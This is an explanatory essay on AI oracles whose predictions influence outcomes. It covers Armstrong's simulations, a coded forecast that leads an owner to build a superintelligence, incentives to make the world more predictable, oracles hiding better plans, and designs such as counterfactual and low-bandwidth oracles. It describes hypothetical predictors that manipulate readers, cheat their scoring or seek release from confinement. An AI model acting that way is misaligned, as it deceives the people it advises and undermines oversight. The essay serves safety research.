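For Armstrong's gradual route to work, the AI must repeatedly see what happens after people read its forecasts. Its training must also reward it for making outcomes easier to predict, which ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes doesn't do. Finally, a series of small changes, each improving the AI's score, must lead from ordinary predictions to unusual ones.

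The company owner example shows how that path can be missing. She normally earns £100,000, and she closes the firm only if the forecast is below £20,000. If an AI lowers its forecast from £100,000 a little at a time, its expected squared error grows with every step, reaching about eight times its starting level just above £20,000. The error drops to less than half its starting level only once the forecast is below £20,000 and she closes the firm. An AI that keeps only the changes that improve its score would never get that far. The error rises even more on the way up to the gamble, reaching about 900 times its starting level at forecasts of almost £1 million.

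Forecasting for many firms lets the AI lower its forecast gradually and stay right on average, but its error still rises before it falls. Suppose each owner closes if the forecast is below her own limit, and the limits are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000. If the AI forecasts £90,000 for every firm, a tenth of the owners close and the average profit is £90,000, so the forecast is right on average. The same is true of £50,000 and every other figure down to zero. But the AI can't tell which owners will close, so its expected squared error nearly doubles at £90,000 and more than triples at £50,000. The error falls below its starting level only for forecasts under £9,000, when more than nine in ten owners close.

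An AI that experiments could get past this. If it occasionally forecasts zero for a single firm, the owner closes the firm and the error is zero. A training method that rewards this accuracy will gradually make such forecasts more common, even though each one is far from the usual figure. This seems the most plausible version of Armstrong's story, and it leads owners to close their firms rather than try something new.

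### Armstrong's simulation

In another post from 2019, Armstrong simulated four kinds of predictor. At each step, a predictor announces a number x between −5 and 5. The outcome then varies randomly around an average, f(x), and the penalty is the squared error. The reaction function is

- f(x) = 2x + 2 when x is at most −1,
- f(x) = x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 when x is at least 1.

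This curve meets the diagonal at −2 and at 4, so both predictions are self-confirming on average. The prediction −2 is repelling. Announcing −1.9 produces an average of −1.8, and announcing −2.1 produces −2.2, so each correction moves the predictor further from −2. The prediction 4 is attracting. Announcing 3 produces an average of about 4.33, announcing 4.33 produces about 3.67, and further corrections close in on 4.

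The outcomes don't vary when x is below −2.5. Their standard deviation is 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and equals x when x is above 1. A correct prediction of 4 therefore has an expected squared error of 16, while a correct prediction of −2 has an expected squared error of 1. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the error is zero, to represent cheating, such as an answer that tricks the reader or hacks the set-up.

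| Predictor | How it chooses | Where it ended | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | Announces the average of all earlier outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Picks from 11 values | Tries every whole number, then repeats the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| Picks from 101 values | Does the same in steps of 0.1 | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
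| Counterfactual | Learns only from the steps, about one in ten, when the system publishes 0 in place of its answer | 1 | 1 on those steps, all from random variation |

Armstrong ran the predictor that ignores its influence 1,000 times, for 10,000 steps each, from random starting points. About 70% of the possible starting points lie above the repelling point at −2, and almost exactly that share of runs ended at 4. The predictor moves towards whatever outcomes its forecasts have produced and never compares penalties, so where it ends up depends mainly on which side of the repelling point it starts. Its errors were smaller while it was still learning than after it had settled, and none of its runs ended at the cheating answer.

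Retraining can still move a predictor far from ordinary outcomes. Suppose that publishing 0 counts as making no prediction. The baseline outcome is then 1 on average, so a predictor trained on past data would start by announcing 1. Outcomes would then average 2. After retraining, the predictor would announce 2, outcomes would average about 3.67, and so on towards 4. This can happen without rewarding the predictor for influence, as long as the curve stays above the diagonal all the way, as the generous donor's does.

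The two predictors that compared penalties spent 1,000 steps trying their options in turn and the next 9,000 repeating the best. Among the whole numbers, −2 and −3 tied, which explains the even split. The cheating answer lies between 2 and 3, so the predictor with 11 values, all whole numbers, never tried it. The one with 101 values tried 2.5 about ten times and made no error.

Armstrong built the cheating region into the simulation himself, so the simulation shows that a finer search will find a cheat that exists, but not how often real questions have one. The counterfactual predictor gained nothing from the cheat, because nobody read its answer on the steps that counted towards its score.

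### Too many answers to try

Trying every answer is practical when there are only 101. Armstrong's most exotic example was a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. If the owner splits the digits into the right groups and reads them as positions in the alphabet, they spell SUPERINT. She takes this as advice to build a superintelligent AI, which then earns her exactly the forecast profit.

There are 10¹⁴ possible profits up to £1 trillion, counted in pence. If a million firms each tested a different one every day, they would need more than 270,000 years to test them all. Written answers are much harder to search, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words could write about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 words.

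A blind search can still be quick if many answers have the same effect. Any forecast above £1 million makes the owner look for her gamble, so a predictor that picked figures at random between £0 and £20 million would make her look 95% of the time. By contrast, a coded message works only if the predictor publishes one exact figure, or one of a few.

To find such a figure, the predictor must estimate how the reader would interpret a forecast it has never announced, what she could do next and what would result. Even if it could do this, checking 10¹⁴ figures one by one inside its model would be slow. It would do better to choose an action whose result it could predict exactly, then look for a figure that would suggest that action. This is much closer to planning than to continuing a sequence, so the commenter's objection is sound for simple predictors but weaker for a system that can search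 using a good model of people.

### Accurate forecasts without a model of people

Perdomo's learning algorithms for predicting social events seem to avoid this problem, because they only require publishing forecasts, observing the outcomes and correcting later forecasts. The guaranteed upper limit on the mismatch between forecasts and outcomes halves each time the number of cases quadruples. The algorithms therefore suit a school that makes forecasts for thousands of pupils, but not a prediction about a single unprecedented event.

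Perdomo counts a predictor as accurate if its forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and on a chosen list of tests, such as one for each group of people. This standard applies whether or not the outcomes are unusual. He constructs a case where an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely when it is higher. A predictor that switches between 50% and slightly more passes every test that treats almost identical forecasts alike. Always announcing 0% or always announcing 100% would cut its expected squared error from about 0.25 to 0.01, but the accuracy standard rules out both because each forecast would be off by one percentage point on average.

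In other cases, aiming for accuracy can lead to extreme forecasts. One algorithm that Perdomo describes keeps a running total of its past errors. Its simplest version forecasts the top of the range if its past forecasts have not been too high overall, and the bottom if they have.

Suppose this version forecasts profits between £0 and £20 million for 1,000 firms like the owner's, one after another. It has no errors on record, so it starts by announcing £20 million. The first owner takes the gamble, which pays at most £16.7 million, so the forecast was too high. The algorithm then announces £0. The second owner closes her firm, which makes the forecast exactly right. The algorithm announces £0 to every later owner too, because no new error cancels the first one. By the end, 999 firms have closed, and the forecasts have been too high by at most £20,000 on average.

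A predictor that learned from the firms' past accounts would have started at £100,000, stayed there, and also been accurate. So Perdomo's notion of accuracy doesn't reward a predictor for finding unusual outcomes, but it doesn't rule them out. The algorithm led one owner to an overlooked strategy only because it started with no data, and its predictions never pointed to that strategy again.

### Well calibrated and locked in

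*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (2026) describes a market in which every firm similarly stops exploring. Each firm lets an AI agent choose its business model from a catalogue that may contain trillions of options. The agent forecasts the results of each option, chooses the one with the best forecast, and corrects its forecasts using the actual results, which it sees only for the options it has chosen.

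The paper proves that the agents' forecasts for what their firms actually do become almost perfectly calibrated, and that the agents come to choose the options those forecasts rate best. But an option that an agent underrated at the start and never tried can stay underrated for good. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because nothing the firms see contradicts the forecasts, whereas Armstrong's self-confirming predictions come true after people respond to them.

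In one example, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they produce more. Each firm's agent chooses low, medium or high output, and at first expects a profit of 837 from low, 778 from medium and 534 from high. Both choose low output, so the price stays high and each firm earns about 1,013. A firm that switched to medium output while its rival stayed low would earn about 1,125. Neither agent tries this, so neither learns that its forecast of 778 was too low. The firms keep prices high, although their agents never agreed to.

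In this model, the agents can choose business models that no firm has used, but they do so mostly early on, while they are still learning. Such choices become rare while many options are still untried. A manager can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but has little reason to if the firm is already doing well.

This is close to the opposite of Armstrong's worry, because reliance on AI forecasts eventually narrows what firms try. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agents learn only from their own firms' results and that only people can notice that the catalogue is missing something. The paper supports the second assumption partly with a 2023 evaluation of AI systems on reasoning puzzles, which is old for such a fast-changing field. The model is more convincing as a warning about track records, since a firm that checked its agent's past forecasts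 would find them excellent even if the agent had never tried many better options.

### How well AI systems now forecast

Predicting how readers will react is a kind of forecasting, and AI systems have become good forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which the institute says often need judgement about new, one-off events.

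The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human baseline has not changed. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, and suspects that some entrants copy live market prices. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with the baseline.

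Tournaments compare AI and human forecasters more directly. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results. The evidence suggests that the best systems are close to the best people on short-term questions with clear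 answers.

AI forecasters get much of their advantage from speed. *Telling the Future* says that an AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour and can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. Past frequencies help least when nothing similar has happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. One suggested explanation is that forecasting from past frequencies works badly in this field. If nobody has ever published a particular forecast, a predictor has no past reactions to it to count.

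A predictor looking for self-confirming predictions also has to work out what would happen if it announced a prediction P, which is a conditional question. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

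A good conditional forecast may not be enough either, because of the selection bias Hanson describes. Forecasters mostly predict zero profit for companies that are already in trouble, so the forecast may not cause what usually follows it. The institute is studying this kind of problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload and replay with one thing changed. If they showed players different forecasts starting from the same saved game, they could measure a reaction function directly.

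People already act on AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy them. It also reports that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government and advises a large American company on likely regulation. Mantic's co-founder thinks AI forecasting is probably affecting financial markets slightly, because some customers use it when they trade.

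So the repeated feedback that Armstrong's reply depends on could soon be plentiful. But Hindustan Times explains that startups also improve their systems by giving them snapshots of old data and asking about events that have already happened. This practice doesn't reward influence, because a prediction can't change a past event.

### How well AI systems persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, on how far AI systems can change people's minds. The researchers were mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI that tried to persuade them.

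Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they didn't improve significantly.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

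The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. A predictor that publishes a single number can deliver far less information, but one that writes long explanations could persuade people in the same way. Its claims might not need to be true, since inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

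When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Such fading could stop a forecast from coming true if people had to keep believing it for a year. It would matter much less to the company owner, who could cancel her other projects within a week of reading "£10 million" and might not be able to get them back.

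The AI in these experiments also had less to work out than the one Armstrong worries about. The researchers told it which view or charity to promote and gave it a strategy that had worked in earlier studies, so it didn't have to find an unusual goal or a new way to reach one. It also didn't have to predict how far each person would move, which a self-confirming prediction depends on. If an AI announces that 60% of its readers will support a policy and argues well enough to bring support to 70%, its prediction is wrong even though it was very persuasive.

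## How influence through predictions could become catastrophic

The worst results so far are failed banks, closed firms and patients who die without treatment they needed. Armstrong's most extreme example ends with somebody building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Other researchers worry about a slower process, in which a predictor pushes the world to become more predictable because that improves its score.

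### A profit figure with a word in it

In Armstrong's example, an AI forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The owner reads the digits as positions in the alphabet, and they spell SUPERINT. She then builds a superintelligence, which earns her exactly that amount. Armstrong thought that bad things might happen after it had paid her.

He compared the general form to a quine, a computer program that prints its own code. A prediction P causes people to build a powerful AI, and that AI makes P true. Since such an AI could presumably bring about almost any result, this should work for almost any question.

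Armstrong also pointed out that the predictor needn't be malicious or want a superintelligence to exist. With a good enough model of the world, it might work out that this figure would prove correct once announced. But for this owner, £0, £100,000 and £10 million would also prove correct if announced, so something must still make the AI choose the coded figure. An AI that stopped at the first correct answer would probably choose an ordinary one.

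The 14 digits carry about 46 bits of information. An answer rounded to two significant figures carries only 6 or 7 bits, not counting its order of magnitude, which is too few to encode the word. Rounding would turn the forecast into £190 billion and leave only the S. But £190 billion is still 190,000 times what the company is worth. An owner who went looking for a gamble after reading "£10 million" might read "£190 billion" and conclude, without any code, that only a superintelligence could earn that much.

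### What would have to go right

For the coded prediction to work, and for an accuracy-seeking AI to choose it, all of these must hold:

- The owner decodes the message, trusts it and can act on it.
- Somebody can build the system in time.
- The system has a reason to produce exactly the predicted profit.
- No simpler prediction scores as well.

The digits are harder to decode than they look, because few people would think of splitting them into letters and there are 40 ways to do it, including one that gives AIBAAFEAHIADT. Even an owner who found SUPERINT might read it as "superintendent" and decide to hire one.

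Even if she understood the message, she would learn what to build but not how to build it. A company worth £1 million can't build a superintelligence when far richer companies are still trying. A large AI developer might be able to act on the message, but it would already have thought of the idea, so the prediction could only make it hurry or take more risks. A long written answer could also include a design, so free text is much more worrying here than a number.

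Time is also short, because the question was about next year's profit. If the system took eleven months to build, it would have to earn more than £6 billion a day in the twelfth. A question about profits in 20 years would leave more time, but the AI would have to predict a much longer chain of events.

It is also unclear why the new system would earn exactly the forecast profit. A system built to maximise profit would keep going after reaching that figure, and one with other goals might pay the owner nothing. The owner could set the forecast as the system's target, but the predictor would have to predict correctly that she would do this and that the system would obey.

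The new system could also be a version of the predictor itself. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein distinguish an oracle that tries to be accurate when it makes a prediction from one that tries to have been accurate once the outcome is known. If the second kind later gained the power to act, it would try to make its old predictions come true. As with the honest and score-maximising oracles, training on historical data wouldn't reveal which kind a developer had.

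Small chances of failure at each step also add up. Suppose the plan depends on four steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and the owner trades as usual if any of them fails. The plan then works about 66% of the time. If the system pays exactly the predicted amount when the plan works, she would receive about £126 billion on average, £66 billion less than forecast. Lowering the forecast wouldn't help, because the system would aim for the lower figure and still fail about a third of the time. To make the forecast right on average, the system would have to pay about £293 billion whenever the plan worked. So Armstrong's self-confirming prediction can be perfect and exact only if the plan is certain to work.

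The scores are even less favourable. Under squared error, the plan's forecast would score worse than one of ordinary trading if the plan failed more than about once in 41 trillion attempts. The plan does better under the logarithmic score. If the AI gave a probability for every possible profit, and a 50% chance of the exact figure was enough to make the owner try, the score would be about −6.6, compared with −11.7 for ordinary trading. But a forecast of zero, after which she closes the firm, scores almost perfectly under both rules.

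A catastrophe is therefore very unlikely to start with the coded profit figure. The general form is a little more plausible when the AI is asked to predict something that nobody can easily shut down or steady, such as a share price ten years from now. No ordinary prediction of that price would have a small error, and a powerful AI that held the price at the predicted value might be the only way to achieve one. This would still require a reader who could build that AI.

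### Accuracy and a more predictable world

Predictions could also lead to catastrophe more slowly, without a hidden message. Hudson warns that a predictor that maximises its score could push the world towards extremes, because it scores best when outcomes are nearly certain. This could damage healthcare or distort inflation. It could even threaten human existence, because dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

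That argument applies even to a single answer. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a *myopic* predictor, which makes each answer as accurate as it can and never gives a less accurate answer to make later ones easier. Such a predictor still has an incentive to choose a self-confirming prediction whose outcome is stable and nearly inevitable. They add that a predictor that isn't myopic might also try to influence which questions people ask it. They assume only that some predictors could plausibly try to maximise accuracy, not that predictors generally will.

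Bengio and colleagues (2025) write that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might find that changing the world to make it more predictable was a good strategy. They raise a narrower concern about an AI that is only trying to answer correctly now, which is that it could effectively choose between several self-fulfilling predictions.

The difference greatly affects how bad the outcome could be. An AI scored on one answer about the owner's profit gains nothing from making the rest of the world predictable. Once she closes her firm, the AI's error is almost zero, so a larger disaster could barely reduce it.

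An AI scored over many answers can improve its total score by giving up accuracy on one. Under squared error, the worst possible penalty on a yes-or-no question is 1. If the AI expects 1,000 more questions, a completely wrong forecast now lowers its expected total penalty as long as it cuts the average penalty on the rest by more than 0.001. A prediction that made society slightly more uniform, and therefore easier to predict, might do that, even if it looked like an ordinary mistake at the time.

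Such an AI's incentives also depend on how its scores are added up. Hudson and Treutlein note that an oracle maximising total accuracy would have an incentive to get a rapid stream of easy questions, whereas one minimising total inaccuracy would have an incentive to avoid questions altogether. Suppose an AI's average penalty is 0.1 per question. If developers add up the penalties, it loses 100 points over 1,000 questions and none if it is asked nothing. If they instead award 1 point minus the penalty for each question, it gains 900 points over the same 1,000 questions. Both methods reward the same answer to a single question. Over the long run, human extinction could benefit an AI scored on total penalties because it would end the questions, but an AI scored the other way would need a person or machine to keep asking.

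Even a myopic AI may not consider each answer in isolation. Hudson and Treutlein describe an oracle that treats its choice as evidence of what similar systems, including its own future copies, will choose. It might accept a worse score on one question because it expects the copies to do the same and all of them to benefit. That brings back the long-run incentive, although ordinary training on past data doesn't clearly favour this way of reasoning over a simpler one.

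A predictable world needn't be bad, either. A sound bridge is easier to predict than a cracked one, and a country securely at peace is easier than one on the edge of war. As with the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, correct forecasts of a 2% and a 98% chance of war score the same. The argument about dead humans shows that a predictor could score very well in some terrible worlds, but it would still need a way to bring them about, and people who read that the world's population will be zero in 2050 have no reason to help make that happen.

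An ordinary forecast about conflict could do enormous harm. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026), by a legal scholar, describes a politician who predicts that a hostile country is arming for war. The politician's country spends more on its military, the other country responds, and both end up worse off. If each government trusted a forecast that war would start within days, each might prefer to strike first, much as a depositor who expects a bank run prefers to withdraw money before others do. Neither scenario requires a superintelligence or an untried strategy. Hudson and Treutlein think the most predictable worlds might include ones that a malign superintelligence controls, but reaching those worlds through predictions alone raises most of the same difficulties as SUPERINT.

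### How people could stop it

People can refuse to act on a prediction. If the owner sees no good reason to build a superintelligence, the forecast of £192 billion is wrong. But refusal works badly when each person is better off going along with a bad prediction, as in the bank run. A predictor could also favour futures that only look good.

Hudson and Treutlein are somewhat more hopeful about this. They suggest that a prediction only has to look good enough for people to go along with it, so the predictor would gain nothing by making it look even better. There may therefore be little pressure to produce a future that looks wonderful but is terrible. This argument is reasonable, but it is less reassuring if people will accept almost anything that looks slightly better than what they have now.

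People could demand more evidence for a surprising prediction when the proposed action is harder to undo. This would be better than rejecting every surprising prediction, which would be safe but would defeat the purpose of asking. Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. The owner could ask how anyone can know next year's profit to the penny, and an AI without a convincing explanation would lose much of its influence over her.

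A good track record is weaker evidence than it seems. King and Mertens observe that people find it hard to fault a true prediction, and harder still to fault a series of them, even when they can't explain why the predictions came true. They argue that self-fulfilling prophecies don't deserve such easy approval.

An AI's record can improve even if the AI itself doesn't, as an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows. Participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, after an AI had predicted their choice. The AI followed a fixed policy, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour. The rise came mainly from the group for whom it always predicted two boxes.

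In the usual version of this puzzle, known as Newcomb's problem, one box holds a small sure prize and the other holds a large prize only if the predictor expected the player to leave the small one. If the AI always predicts that the player will take both boxes, the second box is always empty and taking both is sensible. So the participants may have been learning the rules of their situation rather than deferring to the AI. Consistent with this, their average belief in its accuracy stayed at about 57.6%. Either way, someone who saw only the results could have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

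Rival forecasters can help too, especially against a message that depends on exact digits. If the owner averaged the AI's answer with a rival forecast of £100,000, she would get £96,058,309,457.10, which can't spell anything because no letter has the number 0 or 60. More importantly, she would want to know why the two forecasts differed so much.

But rivals may agree because they are responding to each other's forecasts, so their agreement isn't always independent confirmation. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes nobody will read its own answer but knows people will read the other's. If one oracle's forecast isn't self-confirming, the other predicts what will happen once people read it, and the first responds to that new prediction. They can stop only when they reach a self-confirming prediction. With the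 newspaper's bank example, an opening forecast of 62% would slowly lead both oracles to 90%. Depositors would then see two respected systems agree that the bank would probably fail.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Sometimes people's reactions make a prediction false, which can prevent a disaster. Levmore gives the less dramatic example of Warren Buffett, whose investment record persuades many people to follow him. If Buffett avoids private equity (funds that buy stakes in companies outside the stock market), other investors may withdraw their money too. The funds then have less to spend, so they keep only their best prospects, and their returns rise. Buffett's pessimism turns out to be wrong, although an initial fall seemed to confirm it.

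Levmore expects investors to learn this pattern if it happens often enough. People get no such practice with a warning about a unique catastrophe, and if they prevent it, they may trust the forecaster less next time.

Scoring for accuracy can make this worse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want someone to act on the answers and so make them false. An oracle with a lot of freedom in its wording may instead phrase its answer in a way that makes it come true.

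Suppose a disaster has a 90% chance of happening, but a clear warning would lead people to cut this to 5%. If the oracle clearly announces 90%, its expected squared-error penalty is 0.77. If it does so in language so dull that nobody acts, the penalty is only 0.09. It could lower the penalty to about 0.05 by explaining the danger and forecasting 5%, but only if people would take precautions against something it had just called unlikely. Scoring the oracle on accuracy therefore doesn't always reward forecasts that let the disaster happen, but it can penalise the clear warning that people most need.

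### When the checks stop working

Many of these protections depend on people reacting differently from one another. If one fund sells after a bad forecast, others can buy the shares cheaply, but if every fund uses the same predictor, they may all sell together.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that when all investors follow a forecast, a price moves by 90p for each £1 change in it, and that this response is proportional to the share of investors who follow it. If a tenth of them do, b is 0.09 and a small push grows by a factor of about 1.1. If they all do, b is 0.9 and the same push grows tenfold. A predictor that was harmless when few institutions used it could therefore become dangerous as more adopt it, even if the predictor doesn't change.

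Its forecasts might look more accurate at that stage. In the film example, the best-scoring forecast was 12 points too high when the slope was 0.6 but only 3 points too high when it was 0.9. An institution that monitored accuracy could see the errors shrink as the public followed the forecasts more closely, and decide to rely on them more.

People also tend to judge each step by itself. Suppose a company's board rejects any plan to change the size of the business by more than 5% in a year, and each annual forecast leads to a 4% rise. After 20 years, the business is more than twice as large, although no plan broke the board's rule. A predictor that gradually learned to influence its readers could benefit from this tendency, even if nobody intended the result.

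A business's board can reverse course once somebody notices the problem, but this could be harder for a government that gives AI systems a little more control each year because every forecast favours the next step and past forecasts have come true. Officials would have to look at how much had changed since the start, while they still had the authority and skills to take control back.

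## Ways of asking for and scoring predictions that limit the influence

The protections described so far depend mostly on how people respond to a forecast. Researchers have also proposed changing how people ask a predictive AI questions or how they score its answers.

Three questions help compare these designs. Does the design remove the reward for influence, so that a forecast no longer scores better because of what it causes? Does it remove the influence itself? And could an unusual answer, such as "£10 million" for a company that earns £100,000, still reach the owner?

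### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their first design a counterfactual oracle. Suppose a firm's owner asks it to predict next year's profit. The oracle produces a figure, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. In, say, one case out of 20, nobody ever reads the figure. An automatic system stores it until the year is over, then scores it against the firm's accounts. In the other 19 cases, the oracle scores zero whatever it answered, and the system shuts it down before the owner reads the figure.

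If F is the profit, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers count, and an erased answer can't affect the profit, so honest reports score best again. The best answer is the average profit when nobody reads the forecast, which for this owner is £100,000. An answer of zero no longer pays off by making her close the firm. Whenever it counts, she hasn't seen it, so she trades as usual and the answer is about £100,000 too low.

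As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. The oracle still gains nothing by giving that answer, because an answer is scored only if nobody reads it. The design therefore removes the reward for influence, as long as no answer can tamper with the automatic scoring.

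Training a predictor only on answers that are erased before anyone reads them doesn't remove the influence of the answers it publishes. In a simulation of 26 companies whose profits respond to forecasts, a small neural network trained this way reached zero error on erased answers, but its published forecasts still had a typical error of about 4.4, when the average company would earn 12.5 without a published forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 25 gets a forecast of 25, then earns 32.5 because people have read it.

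A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong case to ask about, because a person who asks a question knows she will read the answer. In Heitzig's start-up example, the oracle would predict that the founder has a 40% chance of success, but reading this would lower her chance to about 31%.

This is a serious fault if she wants to know what will happen, but less so if she is deciding whether to change anything, since she then needs to know what would happen if she didn't. A warning should also describe what would happen if nobody read it. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on predictions that nobody reads, so it can't improve its score by wording a warning so dully that nobody acts on it.

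But erasing warnings increases the risk of disaster. In the earlier example, a clear warning cuts that risk from 90% to 5%, and erasing one warning in 20 raises the average risk to 9.25%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a general method that might avoid this increase. A system works out the best choice in a model of a world that its designers have made different from the real one, then makes the same choice in reality. An oracle could use a model in which nobody reads its answers. Its safety would then depend on the model, whereas actually erasing an answer guarantees that nobody has read it.

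Erasure also limits which questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle's prediction about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, unless the owner is willing to take her neglected gamble without seeing the forecast, she can't ask whether it would pay off. This is a major drawback for anyone hoping to learn about unexplored strategies, because somebody must sometimes try them without seeing a forecast.

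Other oracles can bring back the influence that erasure is supposed to exclude. If the owner asks a second oracle the same question after an erasure and acts on its answer, the first oracle's best answer is a forecast of how she will respond to the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, but the owner can't make her investors and competitors follow that rule. If ten firms each run an oracle and independently erase one answer in 20, all ten answers are erased together about once in 10 trillion times. A shared random draw would erase them all one time in 20, but the firms would have to agree to use it.

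The oracle can still give an unusual answer if the future in which no one reads its answer is unusual. If an undiscovered fraud is about to ruin the company, the oracle will predict zero, and the owner may close the firm or find the fraud. Even an ordinary answer can change her plans. If she was counting on £300,000, a forecast of £100,000 might persuade her to sell the business and try something new.

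### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer, but the oracle must choose from a list of answers that its designers have written and believe are safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

The owner might let the AI choose from three answers: a profit below £20,000, between £20,000 and £1 million, or above £1 million. The AI then couldn't hide a message in the digits. But if it chose "above £1 million", she would still go looking for the gamble, so an answer picked from a short list can still have a large effect.

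It also doesn't remove the reward for influence. Suppose the oracle scores 1 for the right range and 0 otherwise. If it chooses the lowest range, the owner closes the firm and the answer is certain to be right. If it chooses the middle range, she trades as usual and the answer is right about 99.6% of the time, because her profits occasionally fall below £20,000. So the oracle scores slightly higher on average by choosing the lowest range.

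Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same as it would be if the oracle gave no answer. The owner's question fails this test. If she gets no answer, she trades as usual and the middle range is most likely to be right, but once she reads the answers, the lowest range is the safest choice. However, applying the test requires already knowing a good deal about how she would react.

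The list can also contain actions or projects. An oracle choosing a share from a list of 101 could score 1 if its choice performs best, 0.9 if it comes eleventh, and 0 if it performs worst. For research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The owner could test her plans this way, but staff who knew which plan the oracle had chosen might work harder on it. Keeping the choice secret from them would make the comparison fairer.

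The designers must also reward each answer separately. If one reward covers a series of answers, several that are harmless individually might combine into a harmful message. Answers from several oracles can combine in the same way. Suppose the designers think that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, but the full reply might still be unsafe. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this arrangement only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

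As with any menu of plans, an unexplored strategy can reach the owner only if someone has put it on the list.

### Predictions for each action, and the reward for hiding the best one

If the owner asks for a separate prediction for each action she might take, Heitzig's objection mostly no longer applies, because she is no longer asking what would happen if she never read the answer. However, the predictions together still determine which action she takes, and she can score only the prediction for that action.

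Hudson explains the resulting incentive with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose the true chance of a profit is 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B. If a predictor reports both figures honestly, the owner chooses plan A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it reports 20% for plan A instead, she chooses plan B, which halves her chance of a profit. The predictor's expected score improves to −0.56 because plan B's result is easier to predict. She won't find out that the 20% figure was false, because she never tries plan A.

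The same incentive would lead the predictor to hide the gamble from the owner in Armstrong's example. Under squared error, the predictor scores far better when she trades as usual, so it gains by claiming that the gamble would earn less than £100,000.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single predictor advises a person who always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to write down which outcomes the person prefers. Hudson describes two earlier ways to avoid the problem. The person could choose at random, with every plan having some chance, but would then have to be willing to carry out terrible plans occasionally. Or they could let the predictor choose the plan and reward it by how much they value the result. That requires an accurate measure of what they value, and it gives the predictor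 a stake in the outcome.

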